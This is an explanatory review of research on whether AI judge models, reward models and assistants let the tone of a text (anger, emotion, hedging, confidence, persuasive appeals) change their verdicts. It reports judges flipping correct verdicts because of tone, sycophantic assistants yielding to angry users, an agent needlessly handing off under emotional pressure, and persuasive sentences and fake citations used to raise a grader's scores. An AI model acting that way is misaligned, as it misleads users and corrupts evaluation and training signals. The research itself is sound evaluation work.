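# Should AI judges and assistants discount arguments because they are delivered with hostility?

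## Where tone enters an AI system's judgment

Language models now often grade answers, pick the better of two replies, and decide in conversation whether a user's objection is sound. Tone is the manner of a text (polite, hostile, emotional, confident, hedged), as distinct from its claims and reasons. Researchers want to know whether the tone of a text changes a model's verdict, and whether it should.

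Suppose a programmer submits a loop that should process every item in a list, and a code reviewer writes, "this is idiotic, your loop skips the last element". The reviewer is right, because the loop handles only four items when given five. Anyone can confirm this by running the code, and the result would be the same if the comment had begun with "nice work, one small thing". If a language model has to decide whether the objection holds, should the insult count against it?

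Real reviewers do write this way. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, read 1,545 emails about rejected changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Most stuck to technical matters, but two thirds of the rest had uncivil features such as name calling or impatience. In one, the sender shouts at a developer in capitals while also pointing to a change that broke things and a tool that needs fixing. The target of an uncivil comment most often dropped out of the discussion. This harm from hostility between people is a good reason for a code of conduct, but not for thinking that the rejected changes were sound.

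### Judge models and reward models

A judge model is a language model used to evaluate text. It receives an instruction, often with a rubric (a list of criteria), along with a question and one or more answers. In single scoring, it rates one answer, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise choice, it picks the better of two. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Justice or Prejudice?* that the surrounding context easily sways single scores when the judge has no reference answer to compare with.

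Judges of this kind are already used where their verdicts have consequences. *Jagged Judges* (2026) lists their use in benchmarks, in sorting content in live products, and in the loops that train and grade the most advanced models. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes uses in telecoms. In one, a model proposes a change to a network's configuration and a judge grades the proposal before the network is changed. In another, a judge monitors a customer-support chatbot and decides when a human should take over.

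A reward model also scores answers, but developers use its scores to train another model. The usual kind, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It learns to do this from people's choices between pairs of answers. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes reward models that only output a number from "generative" ones, which state a preference in words, sometimes after writing an analysis of each answer. A generative reward model is in effect a judge model whose verdicts are used to train another model.

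OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company gives its model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If the ratings contain a tone penalty, meaning that the same content scores lower when its tone is hostile, many updates can turn that penalty into a habit of the trained model. A cheaper method can have the same effect. Smaller companies, as Gao and colleagues observe, often train their own models directly on answers that scored highly, and those models also learn whatever the judge liked about the answers.

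### The judged text, the arguing user and the instruction

Tone can get into this machinery at several points, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

Tone enters most obviously through the text being judged, as when someone pastes the reviewer's comment into a prompt and asks a judge model whether the comment is correct. The model has no stake in the answer and no earlier statement to defend.

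The situation is different when the model is an assistant talking with a user and wrote the loop itself. The user replies that the code is idiotic and skips the last element. The words are the same, but now they challenge the model's own answer and come from the person it is supposed to help. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested the effect of this difference in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions, one from the model under test and one from another model. They presented the rival answer either as a user's follow-up message or side by side with the original for the model to judge. Models accepted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up. This tendency is commonly called sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user because the user wants agreement, not because the user is right. So a model that judges well between two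 texts may still give in, or stubbornly defend its answer, when one of the texts comes from an annoyed user.

Finally, the person instructing the judge can be rude to it even when the judged text is neutral. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, tested this with eight judge models that scored, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage was to a search query. They kept the rubric identical and varied only the wording around it, over five levels from "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations." to effusive gratitude. Most of the judges changed little. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which under a neutral instruction scored passages about half a point higher on average than the human assessors did. Rude and deferential instructions both made it stricter, and its agreement with the assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose by about 0.05 from 0.43.

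Zhang and Li suggest that the instruction changed the judge's strictness (how much it demands before it accepts anything) but left its discrimination (how well it tells good from bad) roughly the same. The similar results for insults and flattery support this reading over the conclusion that either one makes the judge work better.

The human assessors happened to be stricter than the model, so anything that made it stricter would have looked like an improvement, though more lenient assessors would have made the same change look harmful. The rude wording also told the judge to skip explanations, as Zhang and Li acknowledge, so rudeness was not the only thing that varied.

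Researchers have also tested whether models answer questions better after a rude or a polite prompt, with mixed results. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with a neutral tone than with any other, while the smaller Flash Lite did best with mildly assertive prompts, whether polite or rude. These findings are about how to address a model, so they provide little evidence about how it treats a rude argument.

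### What the word "tone" covers

The reviewer could have delivered the same bug report in many ways. Hostile delivery, such as "This is idiotic", adds insults, contempt, anger or swearing to a claim without changing its content. "I've been up all night with this, please, your loop skips the last element" is emotional but not insulting. "Thanks for this, could you check the last element?" is polite. "Your loop skips the last element, no question" is confident, and "I think your loop may skip the last element" is hedged, meaning its wording expresses uncertainty.

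Studies often group several of these into one category. Ye and colleagues test for "sentiment" bias by rewriting answers to carry an emotion. Their sample answer opens with "Regrettably" and laments the cruelty of reality, which is gloomy but not rude. Gao and colleagues define "Sentiment (Tone) Bias" as the influence of emotional tone or politeness, which are two different things. Neither test's score shows how a judge would treat contempt.

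*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a study of how AI systems decide consumer complaints against banks, divides the features of a complaint more finely, into delivery (how the writer puts it), structure (how the writer organises it) and content (what the writer alleges). It measures confidence, politeness, rudeness and emotional intensity with separate questions. The separation matters because a frightened customer can score high on emotion and zero on rudeness, and a curt one can score low on politeness without insulting anybody.

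Hedging is hard to separate from content because "I think" is sometimes a verbal habit and sometimes information. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) pairs hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers, but in one pair "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" becomes "My greatest strength is problem-solving", which is a different claim. Priest's study counts confidence as delivery, yet its instructions for checking the rewrites treat "the bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" as factually different. Hostility is easier to remove, because "idiotic" adds an opinion about the code without changing the report of the bug.

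Even so, people do not always agree on what is hostile. Ferreira and colleagues showed three kernel emails to a small group of open source contributors. Two automatic sentiment tools had rated one of the emails negative, but half the contributors called it civil. The email's recipient, who happened to be in the room, explained that the sender was a colleague of twenty years and not a native speaker of English.

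### Judging a claim and judging a reply

A judge model may be asked whether a claim is correct or, as a separate question, whether a reply is a good one to send to a person. Suppose two comments both report that a loop skips an element, and one of them uses the word "idiotic." Tone is irrelevant to whether the loop skips an element. But if the judge is choosing which comment to send to a nervous new programmer, it makes no mistake by preferring the one without "idiotic."

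Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, draw a related distinction between the judgment a model reaches and the way it engages with someone who disagrees. Their example is a user who likes a bad poem. A model can acknowledge why the user likes it and then name its flaws, or it can give the same verdict by calling the poem bad and the user wrong. They showed 200 people pairs of replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Both replies in a pair said the asker was in the wrong, but one engaged more with the asker's side. Participants rated these more receptive versions 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale when the original came from a human commenter, and 0.13 points higher when it came from a model. They also expected the asker to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. The participants were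 bystanders guessing at someone else's reaction, but their responses are fair evidence that an assessment of a reply should include its manner.

Conversely, a gentle tone can be mistaken for a lenient judgment. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but common measures of social sycophancy rated them as more sycophantic.

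Using one score for both correctness and tone causes problems. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users among the considerations behind its reward signals. Each is reasonable, but if a rude, correct bug report gets a 6 where a civil one gets an 8, the score doesn't show whether the judge marked it down for accuracy or for tone. A system that discards everything scored below 7 would then lose a correct report.

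### Tone invariance

For judging claims, the natural standard is tone invariance: the same verdict on a claim whatever tone it comes in. Write J for the verdict, q for the question, a for the answer, and t(a) for that answer rewritten in another tone with the same content. Then a judge is tone-invariant if

J(q, a) = J(q, t(a))

for every such rewrite. The two texts, a and t(a), form a matched pair. This is the comparison that Ye and colleagues use for biases in general: run the judge, alter the input in a way that should not matter, run it again and see whether the verdict has moved. In pairwise choice, the winner should stay the winner after one of the answers changes tone. For a user who argues back, a is the objection. For a rude instruction, the rewriting applies to the instruction while q and a stay fixed.

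The definition depends on "the same content", which is hard to guarantee. Priest had language models rewrite complaints in the styles of different social groups and instructed them to preserve every fact. When two other models checked a sample, one flagged a change that could affect the decision in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they rarely flagged the same ones. If a rewrite changes "the bank took $400" to "the bank took some money", a different verdict isn't evidence of bias.

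A judge's decisions can also vary when the tone stays the same. One of the systems in Priest's study changed its decision in 2.5% of cases when it scored the same text again, so a few unequal scores prove little until someone has measured that background rate. Tone invariance is also worth having only in a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 satisfies the equation too.

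### Dismissing the rude and giving in to them

If an evaluator dismisses the reviewer's correct objection in the opening case because it came with an insult, the bug stays in the code. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake by giving in to a rude speaker who is wrong. For example, a user might angrily insist that a correct loop skips an element, and the assistant might apologise and break the loop.

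*FIGS* (2026), which tests sycophancy over several turns of conversation, usefully defines giving in as dropping a position under insistence, rising anger or signs of distress when the user has added nothing relevant to the dispute. A model therefore does nothing wrong if it changes its answer because an angry user points to the line of code where a loop stops early, since the user has added something relevant. Emotional pressure can also lead a system to act badly without persuading it to agree. In *XYEval* (2026), where simulated users press bad advice on AI agents, an outburst such as "Are you calling me a liar?" could push the agent into handing the conversation to a human when that did not help.

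Neither failure has much to do with whether an assistant should put up with abuse. An assistant can object to the word "idiotic" and still fix the loop. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) studies users who are repeatedly hostile while making a legitimate request, and one of the responses it considers is to set a boundary and continue the task.

Correcting one of the two failures can make the other worse. Training an assistant to hold its position under angry pressure protects it from the user who is wrong, but if the training only makes the assistant harder to persuade, the reviewer who has found a real bug will have a harder time too. Training it to yield more readily makes it easier for both of them to persuade. Neither change makes the assistant better at telling valid objections from invalid ones, which is what the reviewer needs.

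## How judge models score angry answers

Later studies of emotional answers build on a 2024 measurement by Ye and colleagues. They assembled a suite of bias tests called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases) and ran it on six judge models, which newer ones have since replaced. One test adds an emotion such as anger to an answer and checks whether the judge still picks the same winner. When anger was added to the better answer, most of the judges usually switched to the other one. That is a large tone penalty, but the way the test pairs were built makes it hard to interpret as a penalty on correctness.

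### The CALM test

Ye and colleagues took 500 questions with known solutions from three public collections: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and ScienceQA (school science). GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each question, both of which had to be accurate and complete. The better one also had to be clear and coherent, while the worse one had to be less clear, less coherent and less satisfying for the user.

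In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran the test on newer models and reprinted some of the pairs. In one pair, the question is the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. Both answers reach $1. The better one explains the steps in three plain sentences, while the worse one includes "boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "dude".

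GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer of the pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its length, content and conclusion. In one angry example, the question is how much two cars cost together if the blue one costs $100 and the red one is 40% cheaper. The rewritten answer opens with contempt for the person who asked, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" It still subtracts $40 to get $60 for the red car, then adds the two prices to get $160.

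The judges were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4 and Qwen2-72B. Each read the question and both answers, wrote a short comparison and named a winner. Write y for the winner a judge names at first, y′ for the winner it names when it sees the identical pair again, and ŷ for the winner it names after one answer has changed tone. Over N pairs,

robustness rate = (number of pairs with ŷ = y) / N

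consistency rate = (number of pairs with y′ = y) / N

The consistency rate is the background against which to read the robustness rate.

The paper lists 500 items for the tone test, but Lukassen and colleagues found emotional rewrites for only 150 of them in the released data, 50 from each collection. The percentages below may therefore be based on fewer pairs than the paper implies.

### Anger on the better answer and on the worse one

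The effect of anger depended almost entirely on which answer carried it. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | Anger on the better answer | Anger on the worse answer | Same pair judged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64 | 95 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 37 | 92 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 99 | 99.8 |
| GLM-4 | 38 | 95 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 97 | 99.9 |
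| Qwen2-72B | 28 | 93 | 99.4 |

The last column rules out ordinary inconsistency as the cause. Confusion is not a good explanation either, because a judge choosing at random after the rewrite would still have picked its original winner about half the time. Five of the six judges picked it much less often than that and tended to choose the answer they had previously rejected.

Ye and colleagues report a single sentiment score for each judge, which hides most of the difference between emotion on the better answer and emotion on the worse one. GPT-4o's score is 0.699, meaning that it keeps its verdict about seven times in ten on average. That score is the mean of eight rates, one for each of four tones on each answer. The rates average 0.417 when the better answer is emotional and 0.982 when the worse answer is. GPT-4o therefore changes its verdict nearly six times in ten when the better answer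 is emotional, and about three quarters of the time when that answer is angry.

When the worse answer was the angry one, a penalty could not change the winner because that answer was already losing. The high survival rates in those cases therefore don't mean that anger had no effect on the judges' scoring. Lukassen and colleagues' rerun included eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so their output can change even when the winner doesn't. In the median model, making the better answer angry lowered its probability by 0.47, while making the worse answer angry lowered its probability by 0.05. Before any rewriting, the median model picked the better answer in 99% of cases, so the worse one had little probability left to lose. A test that puts anger only on the worse answer would find almost no penalty in any of these judges.

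ChatGPT's judgments changed least, which Ye and colleagues cite as an example of an advanced model doing worse than a simpler one. ChatGPT may just have been less sensitive to how answers are written, whether clearly or angrily. A judge that is less sensitive to differences between two answers will also look steadier when one of them is changed. In the rerun, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better of the two unaltered answers 87% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

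### The "laughter" verdict

Ye and colleagues print one case in full, with the judge's explanations. The question is whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter", which mark the first and last entries on the page. Both answers give the correct choice, no.

The better answer calmly says that dictionaries are alphabetical and that "laughter" comes after "litter", so it must be on a later page. The worse answer is chatty, calling the guide words signposts and comparing "laughter" to a friend who arrives late and misses the party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the calm answer, describing it as more straightforward and educational.

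The angry version makes the same points in the same order as the calm answer, but adds that this is "not rocket science" and ends with "Get it right!" This time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the chatty answer. It wrote that both answers were correct and that the angry one was "more direct and technically precise", but that its "confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users" and the chatty one conveyed the same information in a more palatable way.

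According to its own explanation, the judge recognized both the anger and the merits of the content, but based its decision on the tone. Judge models generally seem able to detect tone. When Ye and colleagues asked two of the judges to look for bias in judging prompts, GPT-4-Turbo identified the emotional rewriting in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%.

The judge also missed a mistake in the angry answer, which reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. "Laughter" begins with "la", "lever" with "le" and "litter" with "li", so "laughter" comes before "lever", on an earlier page. The calm version contained the same error, but the judge had praised that version for accurately describing how dictionaries work. Ye and colleagues don't mention the error in their commentary on the case either.

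This makes the example an awkward illustration of a good answer losing to a nicer one. The chatty answer hints at the same mistake in its line about a friend who arrives late, but it says only that the word is "alphabetically off". There was a decent argument for preferring it both times on accuracy alone. The judge preferred it only after the anger appeared, and gave the anger as its reason. A judge can be biased by tone and careless about its reasons in the same verdict, and a robustness rate measures only the bias.

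### What the pairs can show about correctness

Both answers in a CALM pair reach the right result by design, so a judge that switches from one to the other still picks a correct answer. The data contain no evidence that the judge rated the angry answer as false, and in the "laughter" case its output described that answer as correct.

Ye and colleagues told the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but they didn't tell it to ignore tone. Someone who asks what two cars cost and gets "for crying out loud" in reply has arguably received a less helpful answer, and a judge that marks it down for that has followed its instructions. CALM had its judges choose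 a reply to send to a person, which is the kind of task, discussed in the previous section, where manner is a legitimate consideration.

The rewriting is also a weak point, because the better answer led on clarity and coherence, and an outburst can damage both. In the car example, the angry version keeps the sums, but the reader has to find them among the exclamations. If the rewrite removes the better answer's advantage in clarity, a judge that changes its verdict has simply applied the criteria to a worse text. Lukassen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say that only rewrites that keep clarity the same could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

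When two answers are both correct, an angry tone can outweigh a difference in quality that otherwise decides nearly every verdict. This doesn't show that judges reject correct answers for being angry, but it still matters when people use these verdicts to rank answers or choose which ones to train on. The angry answer will rank lower, and the ranking won't show that the judge considered it correct.

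CALM's tone test never pairs a calm wrong answer with an angry right one, and neither do the reruns that use its data. The results therefore don't show that the same judge would prefer the calm wrong answer, or that it would call the rude reviewer's bug report false if asked only whether the report was true. A penalty this large may well affect judgments of truth too, at least where the judge is unsure, but testing that would take a different experiment.

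### The same test on 2026 models

The effect has persisted through two years of model development. Lukassen and colleagues gave the 150 items with emotional rewrites to five newer judges: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also reran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They kept the original instruction but shuffled the order of the answers, because the released data always shows the better one first.

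The older models gave similar results in the rerun. Across all tones and both sides, GPT-4o kept 69% of its verdicts, compared with 70% in the original study, and GPT-3.5 Turbo kept about 80% in both. The original result therefore did not depend on the position of the better answer.

The next table shows how often a verdict survived when the emotion was on the better answer, in percent.

| Tone on the better answer | Six judges of 2024, range | Five judges of 2026, median (range) |
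|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 61–80 | 56 (45–70) |
| Sad | 26–66 | 25 (21–47) |
| Angry | 24–64 | 20 (9–23) |
| Fearful | 24–64 | 24 (17–41) |

As before, anger changed the judges' verdicts far more often when it was on the better answer. The five newer judges kept a median of 99% of their verdicts when the worse answer was angry. When the better answer was angry, the most robust of the five kept 23%, about the same as GPT-4o's 24% in 2024.

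These judges mark down more than hostility. Frightened answers contain no insults but lose about as often as angry ones, and the better answer loses more than four verdicts in ten even when its tone is cheerful. A simple preference for pleasantness would have helped the cheerful version, or at least not hurt it. The judges seem to prefer the neutral manner of a textbook, which is reasonable for arithmetic and school science. Anger may have an additional effect in the newer models, where its range is the lowest of the four, but five judges and 150 items give only a hint of this.

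Other biases shrank over the same period. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues calculate "beyond chance" by subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate. Emotional tone, averaged over both sides, changed 17 and 30 for the two older models and between 29 and 38 for the newer ones. The data fit two explanations. The effect of tone may be a bias that developers have overlooked while fixing better-known ones, or it may be a judgment about suitable manner, which more capable judges would be expected to make more consistently.

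The rerun partly addresses the objection about clarity, because it includes other rewrites of answers from the same collections. In one, GPT-4-Turbo padded the better answer with redundant sentences. The median 2026 judge picked the better answer 97% of the time before the padding and 85% of the time after it. After an emotional rewrite, it picked the better answer only 30% of the time, with the four tones pooled. So having GPT-4-Turbo rework an answer, even in a way that makes it more tedious to read, reduces how often judges pick it far less than making it emotional does.

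In another test, GPT-4-Turbo kept the better answer's conclusion but replaced its reasoning with deliberate nonsense. In one example, the price of the pen follows from parallel universes and the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. The median 2026 judge turned against the nonsensical answer in 93% of cases and against the angry answer in 80%. Any loss of clarity in the angry rewrites is unlikely to do nearly as much damage as the nonsense, so some of the penalty is probably due to tone itself. How much is unknown, because nobody in either study asked people how clear the angry versions were.

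Lukassen and colleagues also report that, in the tone test, differences between prompts account for 90% of the variation in whether the judges' verdicts flip. They suggest that some rewrites may have changed more than the tone. But their calculation combines cases where emotion was added to the better answer, which usually flips the verdict, with cases where it was added to the worse one, which almost never does. Much of the 90% must come from that difference, so the figure is weaker evidence of faulty rewrites than it seems.

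In the typed decision models, most irrelevant cues, such as a claim that the majority prefers one answer, mainly changed verdicts that were already uncertain. Outside the tone test and a test with fake citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone also flipped confident verdicts, so an operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss many of the verdicts that tone changed.

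### Emotion on a weak answer, and answers scored alone

A different benchmark found much smaller effects. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already compared and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove emotional wording from the preferred answer and add it to the rejected one. They then counted how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong. Over 397 pairs, the loss was 3.0% for Kimi K2, 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.3% for o4-mini.

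These numbers don't contradict CALM's result for emotion on the better answer, because Zhou and colleagues put the emotion on the weaker one. They tested whether emotion can win a verdict for a weak answer, and with the stronger models it rarely can. A judge that dislikes emotional writing would do very well on this test. CALM's judges also kept nearly all their verdicts when the emotion was on the worse answer. The example Zhou and colleagues give is also cheerful: a wrong answer declares it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

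Tone did sway some weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 22.3% of its correct verdicts, and four models trained specifically as judges lost between 20.6% and 51.4%. Part of this is probably instability, since a judge that answered at random would lose half of its correct verdicts on a second pass, and Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the losses that a repeat run would produce anyway. In Lukassen and colleagues' rerun, GPT-3.5 Turbo also became slightly less accurate when the emotion was on the worse answer, while the newer judges became slightly more accurate. Emotion may therefore improve an answer's chances with some older judges and reduce them with the newer ones.

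Zhou and colleagues criticise CALM for counting any changed verdict, whether or not the first one was right. This matters little for the tone test, because most judges picked the better answer nearly every time before the rewriting. In their own procedure, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the altered pairs and kept only those where its verdict still matched the human preference. This removes pairs where the rewriting really did reverse which answer was better, but it also removes pairs where the emotion misled Gemini, which are the ones most likely to mislead similar judges.

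All of these tests make the judge choose between two answers. Gao and colleagues, in their 2025 study of communication systems, had judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, which is closer to how a company would monitor a support chatbot. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller models trained for judging. For each of 50 questions, the study compared a clean answer with eleven altered versions, one of which changed the sentiment. Almost all the altered versions scored lower on average than the clean ones. Changes of style generally lowered scores less than invented references or factual errors did. With GPT-4o, for example, wordiness lowered the average from 9.12 to 8.78, while a factual error lowered it to 4.00. Gao and colleagues plot the sentiment scores but do not discuss them separately.

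Their study would be poor evidence about anger even if its number were precise. As the previous section noted, its sentiment test was not designed to test contempt, and the way answers were selected is a bigger problem. GPT-4o wrote each altered version, a GPT-4o judge scored it, and any version that scored below 9 was revised, to keep quality high so that only the bias would differ. But this meant that answers marked below 9 for their tone were revised too, which could have removed the penalty the study was trying to measure.

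It is also unclear how well this filter worked. Answers with factual errors should have passed the filter only if they scored 9 or more, yet they averaged 4.00 with GPT-4o in the final test. That test used a detailed scoring rubric, which made GPT-4o stricter in the study's other comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 1 point. If the filter did work for the sentiment versions, it removed the answers with the largest tone penalties before the measurement began.

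## How judge models score confident, hedged and persuasive answers

A judge that rewards confidence rejects some correct answers, as does one that penalizes anger, and it also accepts some wrong answers because they sound confident. Suppose one reviewer correctly writes "I think this loop may skip the last element" and another writes "This loop handles every element, no question". If the judge treats confidence as a sign of quality, it sides with the second reviewer and the bug stays in the code, even though nobody was rude. A correct but blunt comment can also lose to the same polished, false one.

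### The early finding of a hedging penalty

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started with 2,000 chatbot answers to factual questions, each already marked right or wrong by people. They had GPT-4o add phrases of certainty ("very confidently") or doubt ("I'm not sure") to the answers, and annotators then smoothed the wording. Five judge models decided whether each chatbot answer was correct, given the question and a reference answer.

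When the correct answers came from GPT-4, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of them in plain wording but only 73.7% when they were hedged. The acceptance rate of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-Turbo's rate hardly changed. People doing the same task on a sample of 100 items were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones.

Hedging also helped the judges catch wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 88.6% when they were hedged. So hedging mostly made the judge stricter, and it lost more right answers than it caught additional wrong ones.

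Emphatic confidence did not help either. In a second test, where the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair, GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both answers were plain. When the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o picked it 88.3% of the time against a plain wrong answer and 90.3% against an emphatically confident one, so the emphasis slightly hurt the wrong answer. Plain statements did best with the judges, much as neutral answers did better than emotional ones with CALM's judges.

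The penalty for hedging was largest when the two answers could be equally correct. Lee and colleagues first had Llama-3-70B judge pairs with exactly one correct answer. Hedging that answer lowered its win rate from 88.5% to 72.0%. They then had the same judge compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither might be correct. Hedging the stronger model's answers lowered its win rate from 58.6% to 22.8%.

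### Confidence when two answers are equally right

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested that pattern directly. They took 320 short factual questions, each with a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, and wrote every answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). Each answer had a confident version, which simply stated it, and a hedged version, which put "I think", "probably" or an equivalent in front. The resulting benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 5,120 items (320 × 4 × 2 × 2). The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and it always had the reference answer.

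Scoring one answer at a time, the judge accepted 99.84% of the confident correct answers and 99.92% of the hedged correct ones. It made ten errors in total on the benchmark, seven of them on a question whose "wrong" answer was "Luna," a name for the Moon.

In an earlier pilot with 80 items built from five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the confident correct answers (19 of 20) but only 60% of the hedged ones (12 of 20). Datta and Baitalik reviewed the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. The gap disappeared after they rewrote the templates and enlarged the set.

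This doesn't show that the earlier penalty was also an artefact, because Lee and colleagues worked in English and used different judges and stronger hedges. One of their sample answers opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal, while "I think" is hard to misread that way.

Confidence did matter when the judge compared two answers. It had to name the more correct one or declare a tie.

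| Pair | Confident answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, confident answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never chose a confident wrong answer over a less confident correct one, but when both answers were correct, it nearly always chose the more confident one. It could declare ties, and did so for most pairs in which both answers were wrong.

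Preferring the confident answer can reasonably be defended when both answers are correct. Under the rules for scoring forecasts, someone who was 99% sure of a true answer scores higher than someone who was 60% sure. But confidence in a false answer is penalised more heavily under the same rules, so the hedged answer should win when both are wrong. When the judge did pick a winner between two wrong answers, it chose the confident one about four times in five. Datta and Baitalik offer a simpler explanation for the preference, that a direct answer looks more like the short reference answer beside it.

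The judge had that reference answer, so the benchmark is weak evidence about judges that must work out the truth themselves. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges without a reference answer in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and had a model rewrite the wrong answer as a certainty and the correct one as a possibility. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Yin and colleagues give no scores for the same pairs in plain wording, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with confidence. Some of the hedging is also missing. In their own example, the correct answer is a flat statement that nothing in particular happens to hair and nails after death.

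Invented citations reduced accuracy far more. When the wrong answer cited a made-up study, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 51.0%, which is close to chance. The correct answers in this test could also sound doubtful (one ends with "not totally sure though"), so hedging may have contributed to the errors.

A warning about fake authority raised the three scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. A warning about confident wording raised the two weaker judges' scores on the confidence test to about 96%. It is hard to tell how much the judges improved, because the answer with the citations or confident wording was always wrong. A judge that always rejected such answers would have scored 100%. Testing for that would require pairs in which the confident answer is correct.

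### Persuasive phrases in wrong mathematical solutions

A writer can also seek a higher score by appealing directly to the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with solutions containing errors, which GPT-4o wrote for problems from six mathematics collections, up to 100 from each. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, with and without an added persuasive sentence. A typical sentence tells the judge that the method reflects "reasoning you've consistently supported".

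Hwang and colleagues give detailed results for four of the judges, which makes 24 combinations of judge and collection for each technique.

| Technique | What the added sentence appeals to | Scores raised, out of 24 | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The effort behind the solution | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | The judge's own past verdicts | 22 | 3.6% |
| Identity | The judge's commitment to logic | 20 | 2.3% |
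| Authority | An expert who checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's expertise | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | Agreement among most people | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | Difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |

Pity is the closest of these to the emotional answers of the previous section, and it usually lowered the score.

Persuasive sentences raised the judges' scores slightly. The largest increase from a single sentence was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one collection rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Adding two sentences instead of one could raise a score by as much as 10.6%. The choice of judge mattered more. With no persuasion, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions to competition problems an average of 4.20 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave them 2.92.

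GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of its 42 combinations of technique and collection and rose in the other 14, so Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that every judge they tested is vulnerable overstates its vulnerability. Telling it that most people agreed with the solution lowered its score on all six collections. The averages in the table leave out the cases where scores fell, so even random variation would make them positive.

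Every solution in the study was wrong, so GPT-4o's lower scores were an improvement. The study can't show whether GPT-4o would also mark down a correct solution that came with a plea. A judge that lowers scores for pleading might take marks off a right answer because the student mentioned how hard they worked, which would be a penalty for tone, like the one for anger.

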